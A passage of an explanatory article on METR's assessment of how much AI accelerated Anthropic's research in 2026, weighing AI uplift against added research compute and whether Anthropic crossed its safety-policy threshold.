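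The 80% also applies only to the extra speed in October 2026. If Anthropic's pace had been 1.9 throughout the year, the extra speed would be 0.9, and AI's part of it in October would be 0.72, enough to raise the pace from 1 to about 1.7. For the year as a whole, AI's share was smaller. If it rose steadily from 20% to 80% while the pace stayed at 1.9, AI produced half of the year's extra progress.

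### Whether anything will slow it down

METR tentatively found that no bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

Taken at face value, the finding means only that progress can continue. An input can slow research without stopping it, and a company may be able to overcome a shortage by spending more. METR concludes that there is a significant risk of still faster progress, but that it may have missed an important bottleneck.

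### Why a doubled pace implies a much larger uplift

Cotra asks how much more productive AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers to double the company's pace. By the arithmetic given earlier, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. With equal weights for labor and experiment compute, the productivity uplift has to be the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times.

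That would be enough on the first day, but the uplift has to keep growing as ideas get harder to find. Anthropic had already been moving faster for several months, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 and says substantially more or less is plausible. The adjustment is modest compared with Cunningham and colleagues' example, where ideas become harder to find quite quickly and an uplift of 4 had to reach 12 within six months.

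An uplift of 10 in this sense is an extraordinary claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even with an uplift of 4, a company would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if every technical employee could instead work four hours in each hour without tiring. The gain would have to cover meetings, reading and thinking as well as code. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched that speedup by hiring any number of people.

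Cotra finds it striking that the required uplift is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in Slack polls. The agreement means little, because METR considers the polls very weak evidence and Cotra's figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Kwa had used the amount of code Anthropic merged in the second quarter of 2026 to estimate an uplift of about 2.5. That figure covers only coding agents and predates the newest internal models, so Kwa's and Cotra's estimates could both be right if AI's usefulness grew very quickly over the summer. Cotra's assumptions may also make the required uplift too large.

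Anthropic's own assumptions would require an even larger uplift. In April the company calculated that doubling its pace would take an uplift of about 40, which implies that labor counts for much less than in Cotra's calculation. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the gain, the company's April reasoning implies an uplift of about 24, twice what staff reported in October. Anthropic's formula, METR's attribution and the staff's answers can't all be right unless some other input also grew.

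The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) leads to the same conclusion. If σ is 0.5 and experiment compute grows only as usual, AI uplift can at most double research effort, however large the uplift is. A doubled pace with 80% of the gain from AI needs research effort to rise by a factor of 2.6, so either σ is higher than 0.5 or Anthropic's researchers also had more compute than usual growth would provide.

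### The case for research compute

Tadepalli (2026), the economist whose model of efficiency and capability appears earlier, argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that much of the speedup came from more computing for research. The paper accepts for the sake of argument that AI made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. The company would then have had a strong incentive to give them more computers for testing their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the computing used for research.

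Tadepalli uses the Cobb-Douglas formula with Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for research compute. If agents make researchers four times as productive and the number of computers stays the same, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If the company also provides four times as many computers, progress becomes four times as fast, and the added computers account for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

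The argument depends on how much Anthropic expanded its research compute, which isn't public. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, says that Tadepalli acknowledges this weakness. Computers are expensive, and those used for research can't train the next model or serve customers at the same time. If each doubling of research compute made further compute about 2.5 times as expensive, Anthropic would add much less of it and AI's share would rise to 80%. Tadepalli thinks such a steep increase is unlikely, and also doubts that a company that watches its computing budget so closely would take more than a year to adjust it.

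Interviews in METR's report give Tadepalli some support. According to Barlark, one researcher said they were now limited only by ideas and compute, not code. A company whose researchers are short of compute would have good reason to give them more. But the comment doesn't show that Anthropic did so, and a shortage could equally mean that it did not.

Even if Tadepalli is right about the computers, their contribution may still count as AI's, because research acceleration compares a company with what it would have been without AI. If Anthropic bought extra research compute only because agents had made it worth buying, the whole gain is due to AI. If it would have bought the computers anyway, for example because its revenue had grown, they are a separate cause. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could therefore describe the same events.

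The distinction does matter for government policy. Tadepalli concludes that the result favors rules restricting research compute. If agents can speed up research only when the supply of computers grows with them, limiting computers would hold back much of the acceleration, whichever input it is attributed to.

It also matters for Cotra's inference, which assumes that AI raises labor while research compute grows only at its usual rate. The table shows the uplift needed for the three accelerations that METR considers plausible. It assumes that AI causes 80% of the gain, that half of normal progress comes from algorithms, and that labor and compute matter equally. In the last column, research compute grows by the same factor as the uplift, on top of its usual growth, and the 80% covers both the uplift and the extra compute.

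| Overall pace compared with before | Required speedup in algorithms | Uplift if research compute grows as usual | Uplift if research compute grows with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 17.6 | 4.2 |

These are the uplifts needed at the start of the acceleration, and holding the new pace would take more. For a doubled pace, the required uplift falls from 6.8 to 2.6 if the company added computers as fast as its researchers became more productive. An uplift of 2.6 is close to what Kwa inferred from the code, and it doesn't require researchers to do ten days' work in one. The uncertainty about the pace is just as important, since a pace of 3 times the usual rate requires eight times as much uplift as a pace of 1.3 times if research compute grows as usual.

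### Whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy gives the attribution practical consequences. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company described a substantial speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which expressed less certainty. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

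METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was literally correct, but it did not show that Anthropic was unsure whether the acceleration was above or below two. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

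This uncertainty is consistent with the conclusion of METR's review that the July models carried a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Crossing the threshold does not imply immediate danger, because it is set to give warning before the danger is immediate.

Later figures left the question unresolved. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, and the Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7. Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies tend to list many possible risks in such filings, so the statement is weak evidence of when Anthropic might meet the threshold, but it is a much stronger warning than the public had received in August.

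Cotra went further and concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In her summary, the policy that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for crossing it. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

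METR's result of about 2 comes close to meeting the first condition, but it uses a different baseline. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow one for Anthropic, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had improved its models faster during some earlier period, it could have doubled its pace by METR's measure without doubling it by the policy's. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, and METR saw signs that some growth rates were still rising.

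The second condition is easier to meet because AI only has to be a plausible cause. In April, Anthropic had counted only acceleration caused by AI. With a pace of 1.9 and AI responsible for 80% of the gain, AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7, short of an AI-caused doubling. Under the July wording, the same numbers could be enough. Tadepalli's lower share for AI might still leave it a plausible cause, though under the condition an acceleration in compute should not be the explanation. Whether the condition is met therefore depends on whether research compute bought because of agents counts as AI or as compute.

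Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, replied to METR on the day it published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic had begun the project earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. In the full statement, which ETV Bharat prints, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about.

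That argument is strongest for the methods behind the gains. It is weaker for a rough figure such as how much faster research compute had been growing. Competitors could learn something about Anthropic's spending from that figure, but not how to improve a model. Outsiders could use it to decide between the last two columns of the table. McCandlish said Anthropic was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks of its redactions.

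Others want someone besides Anthropic to make that decision. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the United States Congress subpoena the company so that lawmakers could read the full report. McCandlish sees the project as an example of why outside evaluators are useful, and distinguishes it from the work of the evaluators Anthropic has since promised to embed in the company. He also announced that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast AI is progressing there, including where it stands against its safety policy.
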